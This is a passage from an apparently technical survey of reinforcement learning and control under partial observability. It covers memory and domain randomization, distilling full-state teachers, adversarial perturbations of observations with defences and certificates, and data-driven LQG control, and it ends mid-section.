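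Peng and colleagues found that policies with memory coped with more variation in training and transferred better to the real arm. An earlier project had randomized friction and delay for memoryless policies, which learned to tolerate the differences but could not adapt to the particular robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) widened the range of simulators automatically during training. Their policies with memory showed clear signs of learning about the real hand while using it.

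Memory can make a policy worse if the simulator it trains in doesn't vary. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) trained recurrent policies, which have memory, for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Policies trained without randomization did not transfer consistently to the real robot. According to the paper, a recurrent network may learn to exploit details of the simulator. Randomizing a few simulator parameters was enough to make transfer consistent.

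Randomization acts as a prior over plants, so it doesn't prepare the policy for effects that the simulator can't reproduce under any parameter setting. It also optimises the average over the simulated plants, whereas robust POMDP methods protect against the worst one. Even so, on one of Ni and colleagues' tasks, the recurrent agent trained for the average did better in the worst tenth of cases than a memoryless method designed for the worst case.

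### Unfamiliar situations as hidden state

A task can become partially observable even when the agent's sensors show everything. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy there. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if the chance of that is more than 5 per cent, looking through the windows is the better policy.

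The map shows where the otters are, but the robot hasn't seen enough maps to know how to read every new one. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, one environment is drawn at random from all those consistent with the training data, in proportion to their probability, and the agent doesn't know which. If the prior over environments is right, a policy's average reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward in the new situation.

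In their experiment, an agent labels a picture of an item of clothing and loses 1 point for each wrong guess until it gets the label right. Standard Q-learning produced a policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess is wrong, it repeats it forever. Suppose that the agent gives one label a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the alternatives compare as follows:

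| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier label | Unlimited, since one picture in five never ends |
| Guess at random in proportion to the probabilities | 1.0 |
| Guess at random in proportion to their square roots | 0.8 |
| Try the likelier label, then the other | 0.2 |

Ghosh and colleagues show that the third policy is the best one without memory and the fourth is the best overall. As in the two-state problem, randomness partly substitutes for memory. The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is about each picture, so adding the same amount everywhere can still fail badly.

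Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combination of all four. Where the policies disagree, the combined policy spreads its choices over several actions. They tested it on four video games, with 200 levels for training and new levels for testing. LEEP beat a standard algorithm on three games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm did worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from, while LEEP did not. LEEP's theory covers memoryless policies, however, so the agent hedges between possible environments without working out which one it is in.

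### Teachers and critics that see the state

A simulator has the full state even when the robot won't, and there are two common ways to use it in training. One is to give hidden information to the critic but not to the actor. Peng and colleagues did this with physical parameters such as friction, and called the result an omniscient critic. With friction as an input, the critic can estimate the value of a push more accurately, which gives the actor a less noisy learning signal. The robot runs only the actor, so it doesn't need the hidden values.

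The other way is to train a teacher that acts on the full state, then train a student to reproduce the teacher's actions from observations. In DAgger, the student acts, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches. This approach separates learning what to do from learning to interpret the sensors, and usually trains faster and more steadily than reinforcement learning from observations.

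The student can fail, though, if the teacher never had to gather information. In the tiger problem, a teacher that can see the tiger opens the safe door at once and never listens. The student sees nothing at the start, when the teacher opens the left door half the time and the right door the other half. A student that matches these frequencies exactly opens a door at random and loses 45 points on average. More training doesn't help, because the teacher never demonstrates listening. A full-state critic avoids this particular failure because the actor learns from the rewards of its own actions, including the rewards it gets after listening.

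Even when no deliberate looking is needed, a student may have to act before it is sure of the state. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied when this matters, using a theoretical model in which each observation has a small probability δ of failing to identify the state, in which case it may be misleading. If the state moves predictably, the student can combine several observations, so its errors are mostly confined to the first few steps. If it uses the whole history, its total loss compared with the teacher is then roughly proportional to δ, however long the task lasts.

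If the state also moves at random, old observations go out of date. In the extreme case where every step draws a new state, a student with δ = 0.01 misjudges the state about once in 100 steps, however long its window is. Song and colleagues prove that in some such problems the student's departures from the teacher add up over the task. Their theorem concerns this difference in behaviour, which may or may not reduce reward. Reinforcement learning instead looks for the best policy that observations allow, which may not resemble the teacher's.

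They tested the prediction on simulated walking robots whose policies received short stacks of images. Without motor noise, DAgger did best on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. When they added noise to the motor commands of a humanoid and a dog, reinforcement learning did better than DAgger, and its lead generally grew with the noise. A longer stack sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not DAgger.

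Training the teacher with more motor noise than the robot has can recover some of the loss. Song and colleagues trained teachers at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 for robots with a level of 0.2. The teacher trained at 0.2 suited the task best, but students of some teachers trained with more noise outperformed its student, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. This is probably because noise makes a teacher choose similar actions in similar states, so a student that confuses two such states makes a smaller mistake. The benefit disappeared when the robots had no motor noise.

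### How often researchers ignore the problem

These remedies are well known within reinforcement learning but less so in the fields that apply it. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Defenders rarely know what an attacker has already compromised, so the agent seldom has the full state. The review included only papers from leading venues or with many citations, and two reviewers rated each one.

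| Treatment of partial observability | Papers |
|---|---|
| Clearly partially observable, but treated as fully observable | 20 |
| The same problem to a lesser degree | 20 |
| Handled properly, or not relevant to the task | 26 |

Eight of the 40 papers with a problem acknowledged it but did nothing about it. The true number may be higher, because the reviewers chose the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous. McFadden and colleagues recommend that researchers state that such a task is a POMDP, then either give the agent a stack of recent observations or a recurrent policy, or model the hidden information directly.

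## Observations chosen by an adversary, 2017 to 2026

Sensor errors chosen to do harm don't tend to average out over time the way random errors do. By 2017, researchers knew that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed that policies trained by reinforcement learning have the same weakness. Changes that a person would hardly notice caused the agents' scores to fall sharply in every task and with every training algorithm tested.

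### True states and reported states

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its standard form, the state-adversarial MDP. At each step an adversary sees the true state s and reports a state ŝ to the agent, chosen from a set B(s). The agent draws its action from π(a|ŝ), but the environment transitions from s. A false GPS reading, for example, changes a car's estimated position without moving the car. B(s) usually contains every state whose variables are all within ε of their true values. The dynamics stay the same, unlike in problems with uncertain transition models, and the adversary can't disturb the plant as it can in H∞ control.

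If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions are the reports, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's value under the worst adversary therefore satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s') [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the exact worst case, and some adversary that never randomizes achieves it.

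Zhang and colleagues also bounded how much value the adversary can take away. Let

D = the largest value of ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π(a|ŝ)|

over all states s and allowed reports ŝ. D is 0 if the agent acts the same whatever the adversary reports, and 1 if some report changes its behaviour completely. If no one-step reward is larger than M in size, the loss from any state is at most

2M [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] D

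A slightly weaker bound is easy to derive. A false report redirects at most a share D of the agent's action probability. Each redirected action can lower the return from that step onward by at most 2M/(1 − γ), the difference between the best and worst possible returns. The adversary can do this at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ), giving a total of 2MD/(1 − γ)².

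The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying D is about 19,800, but the agent can lose at most 100, so the bound is informative only if false reports shift less than about half a percentage point of action probability.

### From the bound to a smoothness penalty

The bound still suggests a training method, which is to keep D small. For continuous actions D is awkward to compute, but it is never more than the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the policy draws its action from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance Λ, this divergence is

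½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Λ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Zhang and colleagues compute it for the worst allowed ŝ at each state visited in training, then subtract the sum, weighted by κ, from the training objective. For agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value, the penalty applies when some allowed report would change the chosen action.

Finding the worst ŝ is hard. A gradient search with added noise is simple but can miss it. A convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear units with linear bounds, which gives an upper limit on the change that holds for every ŝ in the set. Either way, the penalty covers only the visited states, while the theorem depends on the largest change over all states, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee a small loss.

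Earlier researchers had tried attacking the agent during otherwise ordinary training, but on a simulated one-legged robot, attacking half of the training steps reduced the score without attacks from 3,168 to 174. With the smoothness penalty, the score without attacks was 3,523, and the lowest score under five kinds of attack rose from 733 to 1,403. On a simulated humanoid, the penalty raised the score without attacks from 5,271 to 6,624. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level in 255 lowered an undefended agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, while an agent trained with the penalty still scored 21.

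### When the best policy depends on the starting state

Suppose that the state is either 1 or 2 and stays the same for the whole episode. The agent earns 1 at each step if its action matches the state, and the adversary may report either state. Let p be the probability that the agent picks action 1 after a report of 1, and q the probability that it does so after a report of 2. In state 1 the adversary makes whichever report gives action 1 the lower probability, and in state 2 it does the opposite. The agent's average reward per step is therefore min(p, q) in state 1 and 1 − max(p, q) in state 2:

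| Policy | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the report | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | ½ | ½ |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards add up to 1 − |p − q|, so responding to the report can only reduce the total. No policy can be best from both states, because it would have to earn 1 in each and the total is at most 1. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every state, but here the designer has to decide which state matters more.

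Zhang and colleagues proved the general point with an example that has three states and a discount factor of 0.99. When an adversary chooses the observations, the return of the normally optimal policy falls from 100 to 0. Choosing actions at random gives 50 from every state, and always taking one particular action gives 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third.

All these policies are memoryless. In the two-state problem, an agent that remembers its rewards can ignore the reports, try action 1, and switch if it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, it collects 10 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, compared with 5 for choosing at random. An adversary who controls only the reports can't prevent this. This strategy requires the agent to observe its rewards while it acts, which isn't always possible after training.

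Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, gave a more general explanation of why memory helps. If the adversary's rule is fixed, the problem is a POMDP whose observation function gives the probability of each report in each state. An agent that knows the rule can use even false reports as evidence. For instance, if the adversary always swaps states 1 and 2, the agent should take the action suited to state 2 when state 1 is reported, and vice versa.

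One demonstration used a small grid with traps, where the adversary could report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The agent used an exact table instead of a neural network, but the adversary could still drive it into a trap repeatedly. The SARSOP solver then found a controller with eight memory nodes that earned almost the full reward against the same adversary. This result does not cover an adversary that knows about the new controller and changes its rule in response.

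### Training against a learned adversary

Alternating training addresses this by updating both sides in turn. With the agent fixed, the adversary learns by reinforcement learning which reports do the most damage. With the adversary fixed, the agent learns to cope with them, using a recurrent policy because its side of the problem is a POMDP. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of this method separately. Their results for a simulated four-legged robot, called Ant, were:

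| Training | Score without attacks | Lowest score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no memory | 5,687 | −872 |
| Standard, recurrent | 5,696 | −513 |
| Learned adversary, no memory | 4,894 | 33 |
| Learned adversary, recurrent | 5,612 | 716 |
| Smoothness penalty, no memory | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Learned adversary, recurrent, smoothness penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory helped little unless the agent also trained against an adversary. On the Ant robot, which has 111 state variables, the smoothness penalty alone protected the agent better than a learned adversary and memory together. On two robots with 11 and 17 variables, the adversary and memory together worked better than the penalty alone. Combining all three worked best on all four robots tested.

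Smoothness penalties and adversarial training probably work better together because they address different weaknesses. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog, it should take the wide bridge. A smoothness penalty makes the agent steer consistently when its observations are slightly wrong, but choosing the wide bridge requires anticipating the consequences of an error.

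### Removing the second learner

Alternating training roughly doubles the number of simulated steps, because the agent and the adversary each need experience against the other's latest version. WocaR, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, avoids the extra steps by also estimating the value of each action if the adversary does its worst from then on. It trains the agent on a mixture of this worst-case value and the ordinary one.

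Nakanishi and colleagues use the fact that whatever the agent loses, the adversary gains. The agent's critic already estimates Q(s, a), the value of action a in the true state s. The value of being in s while seeing ŝ is then

V(s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s, a)

and the most harmful report is the ŝ that makes this smallest, so the adversary doesn't need a critic of its own. In their "soft" version, the adversary picks reports at random with probability proportional to exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α). A small α almost always gives the worst report, and a large α gives nearly uniform noise. Another version mixes the single worst report with uniform noise. Both work with off-policy algorithms, which save simulated steps by reusing stored experience.

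They compared the defences with two standard algorithms, PPO and the off-policy soft actor-critic (SAC), on simulated robots that include a runner called HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker:

| Algorithm and defence | Runner: steps (millions) | Runner: no attack | Runner: worst | Walker: worst | Ant: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, none | 5 | 5,917 | −128 | 540 | −404 |
| PPO, smoothness penalty | 5 | 5,613 | 2,839 | 281 | 3,196 |
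| PPO, alternating training | 10 | 5,082 | 3,504 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| PPO, WocaR | 2 | 4,388 | 1,566 | 3,791 | −637 |
| SAC, none | 1 | 10,985 | −51 | 337 | −1,953 |
| SAC, smoothness penalty | 1 | 6,350 | 2,026 | 5,180 | 68 |
| SAC, soft adversary | 1 | 5,881 | 3,584 | 4,981 | 2,757 |
| SAC, mixed adversary | 1 | 6,027 | 4,647 | 3,442 | 1,487 |

No defence is best on every robot. The new methods have a clear advantage on the runner, but the older smoothness penalty has the highest worst score on the walker (with SAC) and on Ant (with PPO). Scores often varied by more than 1,000 points between episodes, so small differences in the table mean little.

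### What the certificates cover

These worst scores come from the strongest attacks researchers tried, so a stronger attack could lower them. For example, the learned adversary introduced by Zhang and colleagues reduced the smoothness-trained Ant's score to 2,511, compared with 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no allowed change can do more than a stated amount of harm.

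The simplest certificates cover a single action. Using the convex relaxation, Zhang and colleagues proved for every frame of Pong that no change of one brightness level would alter the agent's action. The score therefore couldn't change either, so the proof certified the whole game. In another game, RoadRunner, the proof covered only 47.5 per cent of the actions. After one uncertified action, the agent may reach states that the calculation never examined. Zhang and colleagues concluded that certifying the total reward was impossible for most tasks because the dynamics are too complex.

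CARRL, which Lütjens and colleagues published in 2020, also works one decision at a time. For each action, it computes the lowest Q-value over all states near the observed one, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. The guarantee applies to the network's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong.

Later researchers certified the total reward by changing the policy. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy uses it. If the adversary shifts an observation by ε, the noisy readings with and without the shift have overlapping distributions, and the probability of any outcome changes by at most

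2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is half of σ, this is 0.20, so an agent that completes its task in 90 per cent of noisy episodes will still complete it in at least 70 per cent. The argument concerns only the noise, so it works however complex the dynamics are.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) review several certificates of this type in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. CROP, by Wu and colleagues, gives a size up to which changes can't alter the noisy policy's next action. It also gives a separate lower bound on total reward. Kumar and colleagues bound the expected total reward when the adversary can adapt during the episode. ReCePS, by Mu and colleagues, uses convex optimization to extend such bounds to other ways of measuring the size of a change.

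Li, Panda and Xiang's own certificate is for

(1/β) log E[exp(β × total reward)]

with β below zero, which is the risk-sensitive LQG criterion with rewards in place of costs. The guarantee comes with several conditions:

- It covers the policy with added noise, which may earn less than the original policy.
- The adversary has a total budget for the episode, not an allowance at every step. If the budget is the square root of the summed squared changes, a total of 0.3 spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows a change of only about 0.01 per step.
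- The derivation assumes that the adversary changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues had shown that, for their certificate, an adversary can do its worst by spending the whole budget there.
- The bound comes from sampled episodes and holds with 99 per cent confidence. With 10,000 episodes, the sampling margin is about 1.6 per cent of the range of the quantity being averaged.

In two simulated control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, Li and colleagues found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, especially for large budgets. Too much risk aversion made the policies overly cautious, which lowered the bound again.

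### Errors that no small norm describes

Many sensor failures don't fit a limit of ε on every variable, although that limit makes the mathematics easier. A frozen camera, for example, can keep sending a sharp image that is entirely out of date. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, point out that robots also meet real changes in their surroundings, such as moved objects. In a cooking game, they placed onions or dishes on counters that normally start empty. This greatly reduced the rewards of standard agents, and they argue that existing robust methods may not suit such changes. The agents' observations were correct, so the failure has more to do with unfamiliar situations than with false observations.

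Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many defences for image-based agents look strong only because norm-bounded attacks barely alter what an image shows. In a driving simulator, even a fairly large norm-bounded change left the pedestrians in place. Their own attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make realistic observations with different content, such as the same street without the pedestrians. It reduced rewards by more than half in various environments and defeated every defence they tested, including some that use diffusion models to clean up the observations.

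This attacker is unusually powerful, since it knows the policy and its defences and sees the true state at every step. More smoothing wouldn't solve the problem, because a car has to behave differently when it sees a pedestrian. As in the two-state problem, the agent needs information that the adversary doesn't control, perhaps from another sensor.

### What robustness costs

How much a defence lowers an agent's score without attacks depends heavily on the task. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, the mixed-adversary defence raised the runner's worst score under attack from −51 to 4,647 but reduced its score without attacks from 10,985 to 6,027. If every attack were as bad as the worst one, the defended runner would score higher on average only if attacks occurred in over half of all episodes. Under random noise of the same size, the undefended runner also scored higher, 6,411 against 5,900.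 For Ant, the soft-adversary defence did not lower the score without attacks, which was 6,719 with the defence and 6,583 without it. Under random noise, the defended Ant scored 6,552 and the undefended one 996.

Too strong a defence can also lower performance when there is no attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight κ of the smoothness penalty to its highest setting on the one-legged robot, the agent scored 1,436 without attacks, less than half of the undefended agent's 3,167. Under attack, the penalty alone did not match their alternating training at any setting.

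### Random noise and a limit on lost reward

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, make the cost an explicit part of the problem. They replace the adversary with a noise kernel N(y|x), the probability of observing y when the state is x. The agent then behaves as if its policy were

π_N(a|x) = Σ_y N(y|x) π(a|y)

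and its robustness regret is J(π) − J(π_N), where J is the expected total reward.

Any policy that ignores its observations has zero regret, so regret alone is a poor objective. Suppose a sensor in the two-state problem is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Trusting it earns 1 per step without noise and 0.9 with noise, so the regret is 0.1 per step. Choosing at random has no regret but earns only 0.5 with or without noise. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore rank the objectives, an approach called lexicographic optimization. The agent must first keep its noise-free reward within a set tolerance of the best it can find. Within that limit, training then makes the policy less sensitive to noise. The method provably converges if the underlying learning algorithm does.

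With a tolerance of 1 per cent, they trained agents to cross small grids containing lava or moving obstacles. Reaching the target is worth at most 1:

| Task | No defence | Smoothness penalty | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, no noise | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Lava, uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Obstacles, no noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Obstacles, uniform noise | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

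The lexicographic agents had an advantage because they trained with the uniform noise used in the test. Agents trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.89 and 0.61 under uniform noise, still ahead of the smoothness penalty. But that penalty targets the worst case, and these tests included only random noise.

A policy can use its observations and still have zero regret, as long as noise only ever swaps one action for another that is equally good. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried an objective that penalizes the value lost to noise instead of the change in behaviour. With a different learning algorithm on the obstacle task, it raised the score under uniform noise from 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.43 and 0.45 for objectives that smooth the policy. The score without noise stayed at 0.91. Their convergence proof doesn't cover this version.

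## Learning controllers for linear systems from partial measurements, 2018 to 2026

LQG controllers are fragile because the model never quite matches the plant. Learning from the plant itself does not solve this problem, because the LQG optimum that a learner can approach with enough data is itself fragile. On some plants, the fragility also greatly increases the amount of data needed. Linear systems are a good place to study this because researchers can calculate the optimal controller and compare a learned one with it.

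### Policy search finds the fragile controller

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied policy search to Doyle's counterexample, with the controller acting every tenth of a second. Their policy was a linear system with two internal variables and four adjustable parameters, and its form didn't depend on the plant's equations. The search took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random parameter settings to lower the LQG cost.

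| Controller | Cost | Stable for motor strength | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.980 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best found by search | 148,800 | 0.963 to 1.011 | 0.33° |

Venkataraman and Seiler's search found a controller whose cost was within about 8 per cent of the optimum, but a motor just over 1 per cent too strong makes the controlled system unstable. The learned controller is slightly more tolerant than the optimal one only because the search stopped short of the optimum. The search used exact gradients instead of estimates from simulated runs, so the result corresponds to having unlimited data.

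Such a search might not get close to the optimum, because the LQG cost is not a convex function of the policy's parameters. Zheng, Pai and Tang (2023) proved in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* that every stationary point, where the gradient is zero, is globally optimal if the policy there is non-degenerate. A policy is non-degenerate if, in the matrix that certifies its cost, the block linking the plant's state to the controller's internal state has full rank.

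A gradient search can stall at degenerate policies. Suppose the plant is stable without control, and the controller is ξ' = −ξ + by with command u = cξ. Only the product bc affects the command, so when b and c are both zero, a small change in either one alone does not change the cost. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the controller does not use its measurements and is usually far from optimal. Full-state LQR has no such points. Near the edge of the set of stabilizing policies, the LQG cost may also approach a finite value along one path and grow without limit along another path to the same policy.

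Zheng and colleagues proved a matching result for the H∞ cost, which measures the worst-case amplification of disturbances. This cost is not differentiable everywhere, but its non-degenerate stationary points, defined using a generalized gradient, are again globally optimal. A designer can therefore use policy search to optimize for robustness directly by choosing a cost that measures it.

Venkataraman and Seiler kept the LQG cost but multiplied each motor command during training by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b. If δ stays fixed during a long run, a policy that is unstable for some of these values has an enormous average cost, so the search has to find one that tolerates nearly the whole range. They ran the search 20 times at each of five values of b from 0 to 0.4. As b rose, the policies tolerated larger combined gain and phase errors, but their LQG cost without perturbations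 also rose. The designer can therefore use b to trade performance for robustness. Adding random disturbances to the plant during training does not replace this method, because stronger disturbances shrink the stability margins on Doyle's plant.

Policies that cannot represent the LQG optimum exactly can also lack robustness. In a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, the optimal controller needs four internal variables, but Venkataraman and Seiler searched for controllers with only three. Their 25 searches produced controllers with costs of 0.0075 to 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072. Although the costs were similar, some of these controllers tolerated a gain error of about 30 per cent and others little more than 1 per cent.

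### Treating a fitted model as the truth

A learner can fit a model to data and compute the LQG controller for that model, rather than search for a policy directly. This approach is called certainty equivalence. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, for both LQR and LQG, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε² once the model error ε is small enough.

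The reason is easiest to see in LQR, where the excess cost is an average of the squared difference between the learned command and the optimal one. A small model error ε changes the command in proportion to ε and therefore raises the cost in proportion to ε². With N samples, ε typically shrinks like 1/√N, so the excess cost shrinks like 1/N.

Sarah Dean and colleagues, including Mania, Tu and Recht, had earlier argued for a robust design, which minimizes an upper bound on the cost over all plants within ε of the estimate. Their guarantee for LQR is proportional to ε instead of ε², but it holds for much larger errors.

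The one-variable plant from earlier sections, x' = x + u + w with a noisy sensor, shows both sides. Suppose the fitted model overstates the motor's strength. The table gives the excess cost over the best controller for the actual motor, first for LQG and then for the H∞ controller with γ = 6:

| Actual strength relative to the model | LQG | H∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 22 |
| 95% | 0.16 | 21 |
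| 90% | 0.75 | 19 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 15 |
| 60% | 89 | 7 |
| 50% | unstable | 16 |

Halving the error from 10 to 5 per cent cuts LQG's excess cost almost fivefold, while an error of 40 per cent is disastrous. The H∞ controller is a poor choice when the model is accurate but a much better one when it is not. The comparison is a little unfair to Dean and colleagues' method, which becomes less cautious as the estimate improves, so its excess cost also goes to zero. In their experiments, a version that guaranteed only stability did better at small errors than one that also guaranteed performance. Mania and colleagues explain that when errors are small, the stability-only version's robustness constraint no longer affects the result, so it returns the certainty-equivalent controller.

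The quadratic rate is consistent with Doyle's result because the constant and the largest permitted error both depend on the plant. The theorem describes how the cost falls with more data, but the constants in its proof are far too large for a designer to use it to decide whether a particular model is good enough. The LQG bound contains Γ²⁶, where Γ is one plus the largest norm among several of the problem's matrices. The theorem's scaling makes Γ at least 2, so this factor alone is at least 67 million.

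Partial measurement adds another difficulty, because the matrices A, B and C aren't unique. Rewriting the state in different coordinates changes all three but leaves the relation between commands and readings the same. Mania and colleagues therefore measure the error after choosing suitable coordinates. The robust LQG design in *Sample Complexity of Model-based Linear Quadratic Control* (Zheng, 2022) doesn't require a choice of coordinates, because it estimates the plant's response at each frequency.

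That method applies to plants that are stable without control. Let ε now be the largest error in the estimated response, and U the largest amplification from sensor noise to motor command under the optimal controller. If εU is below 1/5, the relative excess cost is at most 20εU plus other terms that also shrink at least in proportion to ε. Even when εU is 0.01, the first term allows 20 per cent extra cost. Zheng describes a trade-off between optimality and robustness, in which the certainty-equivalent controller's excess cost shrinks faster as the estimation error falls, but the controller tolerates less uncertainty.

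The faster rate also helps a controller that learns while it runs. It has to add random pushes to its commands to keep learning, and these raise the cost. For fully measured systems, Mania and colleagues showed that certainty equivalence with gradually shrinking pushes keeps the total excess cost over T steps roughly proportional to √T, while the corresponding result for the robust method was T^(2/3). Over a million steps, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

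### Stabilizing a plant without learning all of it

Many learning methods need a controller that already stabilizes the plant. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2025), in *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability*, showed how to find one from data when the plant has many state variables but only a few unstable modes, meaning motions that grow without control. Learning the whole plant takes at least on the order of n samples for n state variables. Their method, LTS-P, learns only the unstable part:

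1. It starts the plant from rest many times, applies random commands and uses least squares to estimate how a single push affects each later reading.
2. It discards the early responses. If an unstable mode grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and a stable one halves, then after 20 steps the first is 38 times its original size and the second about a millionth. The late responses therefore contain almost nothing but the unstable modes.
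3. It arranges these responses in a matrix and keeps only the k largest components, where k is the number of unstable modes. This gives a model with k state variables.
4. It designs an H∞ controller for that model and treats the missing stable part as model error.

If k is unknown, the learner can usually infer it from the matrix, because the k largest components are much larger than the rest. The amount of data needed grows roughly as k² (k⁴ in the worst case) and doesn't depend directly on n.

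The last step uses the small-gain theorem. If the unlearned stable part amplifies signals by at most g, the controller must keep the amplification from model error to command below 1/g. As long as the stable part is unknown, the method has to assume that such a controller exists. If none exists, then for any controller, some stable part of the permitted size makes the loop unstable, even if the learner knows the unstable part perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suggest also learning some of the stable modes, which would reduce g but require more data.

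They tested the method in simulations with five unstable modes and an increasing number of stable ones. It needed shorter recordings than two methods that estimate the full plant, and for one of those the required length grew in proportion to the number of state variables. The method is designed only to stabilize the system, so the controller may be far from optimal. It could serve as the starting policy for a method that lowers the cost.

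### Balancing a pole through a camera

A learner that uses a camera also has to turn images into measurements. Dean, Matni and colleagues applied the robust approach to this problem in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019). They assumed a known linear plant and a learned map from images to part of its state. The map may be accurate near its training images and wrong elsewhere, so their controller has to keep the plant close to states that the training data covered.

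Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, tested whether the limits from the stick-balancing analysis also affect learned controllers. They simulated a cart with a one-metre stick and hid the top of the stick from the camera, so the controller could use only the position of the highest visible point. Hiding more of the stick brings the plant's unstable zero closer to its unstable pole. Their formula implies that any linear controller must then amplify sensor noise at some frequency by a factor of at least 2.1 if the top tenth is hidden, 2.9 if a fifth is hidden and 3.9 if three tenths are.

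They also varied the quality of the measurements by giving the controller either the exact position or a neural network's estimate of it from depth images or ordinary colour images. They trained the network on 40,000 labelled images for each setting. Its typical error was 0.03 per cent of the position's range with depth images and 0.25 per cent with colour.

One controller was a reinforcement-learning agent, soft actor-critic, which received the last 200 position estimates, or four seconds of history. The other was an H∞ controller based on a linear model fitted to recorded data. An episode lasted at most 500 steps and ended early if the cart or pole moved too far. The average number of steps survived was:

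| Highest visible point | RL: exact | RL: depth | RL: colour | H∞: exact | H∞: depth | H∞: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 500 | 500 | 420 | 380 | 396 | 361 |
| 0.9 m | 500 | 500 | 252 | 296 | 241 | 229 |
| 0.8 m | 500 | 471 | 125 | 127 | 90 | 24 |
| 0.7 m | 89 | 93 | 81 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

Hiding a fifth of the pole made no difference to the agent with exact measurements, but it cut the survival of the agent using colour images from 420 steps to 125. This fits the theory, in which hiding more of the pole multiplies the effect of any sensor noise. At 0.7 metres, even exact measurements weren't enough to keep the pole balanced.

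The agent also took more episodes to improve and levelled off at a lower score when more of the pole was hidden or the sensor was poorer. Xu and colleagues suspect that on the harder versions only a nearly optimal policy lasts long enough to get a useful reward signal.

The H∞ controller scored lower than the agent, but it reached its best performance with a few hundred data points, while the agent trained for up to 10,000 episodes. The controller often balanced the pole perfectly from a small initial tilt but failed almost at once from a larger one, probably because its linear model holds only near upright. Xu and colleagues suggest that a piecewise-linear model might match the agent's range and still need much less data.

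### How much data any method needs

Experiments like these can't show whether a better algorithm would have needed less data. Lee and colleagues answered that question for LQG with a lower bound on the excess cost of every algorithm in a broad class.

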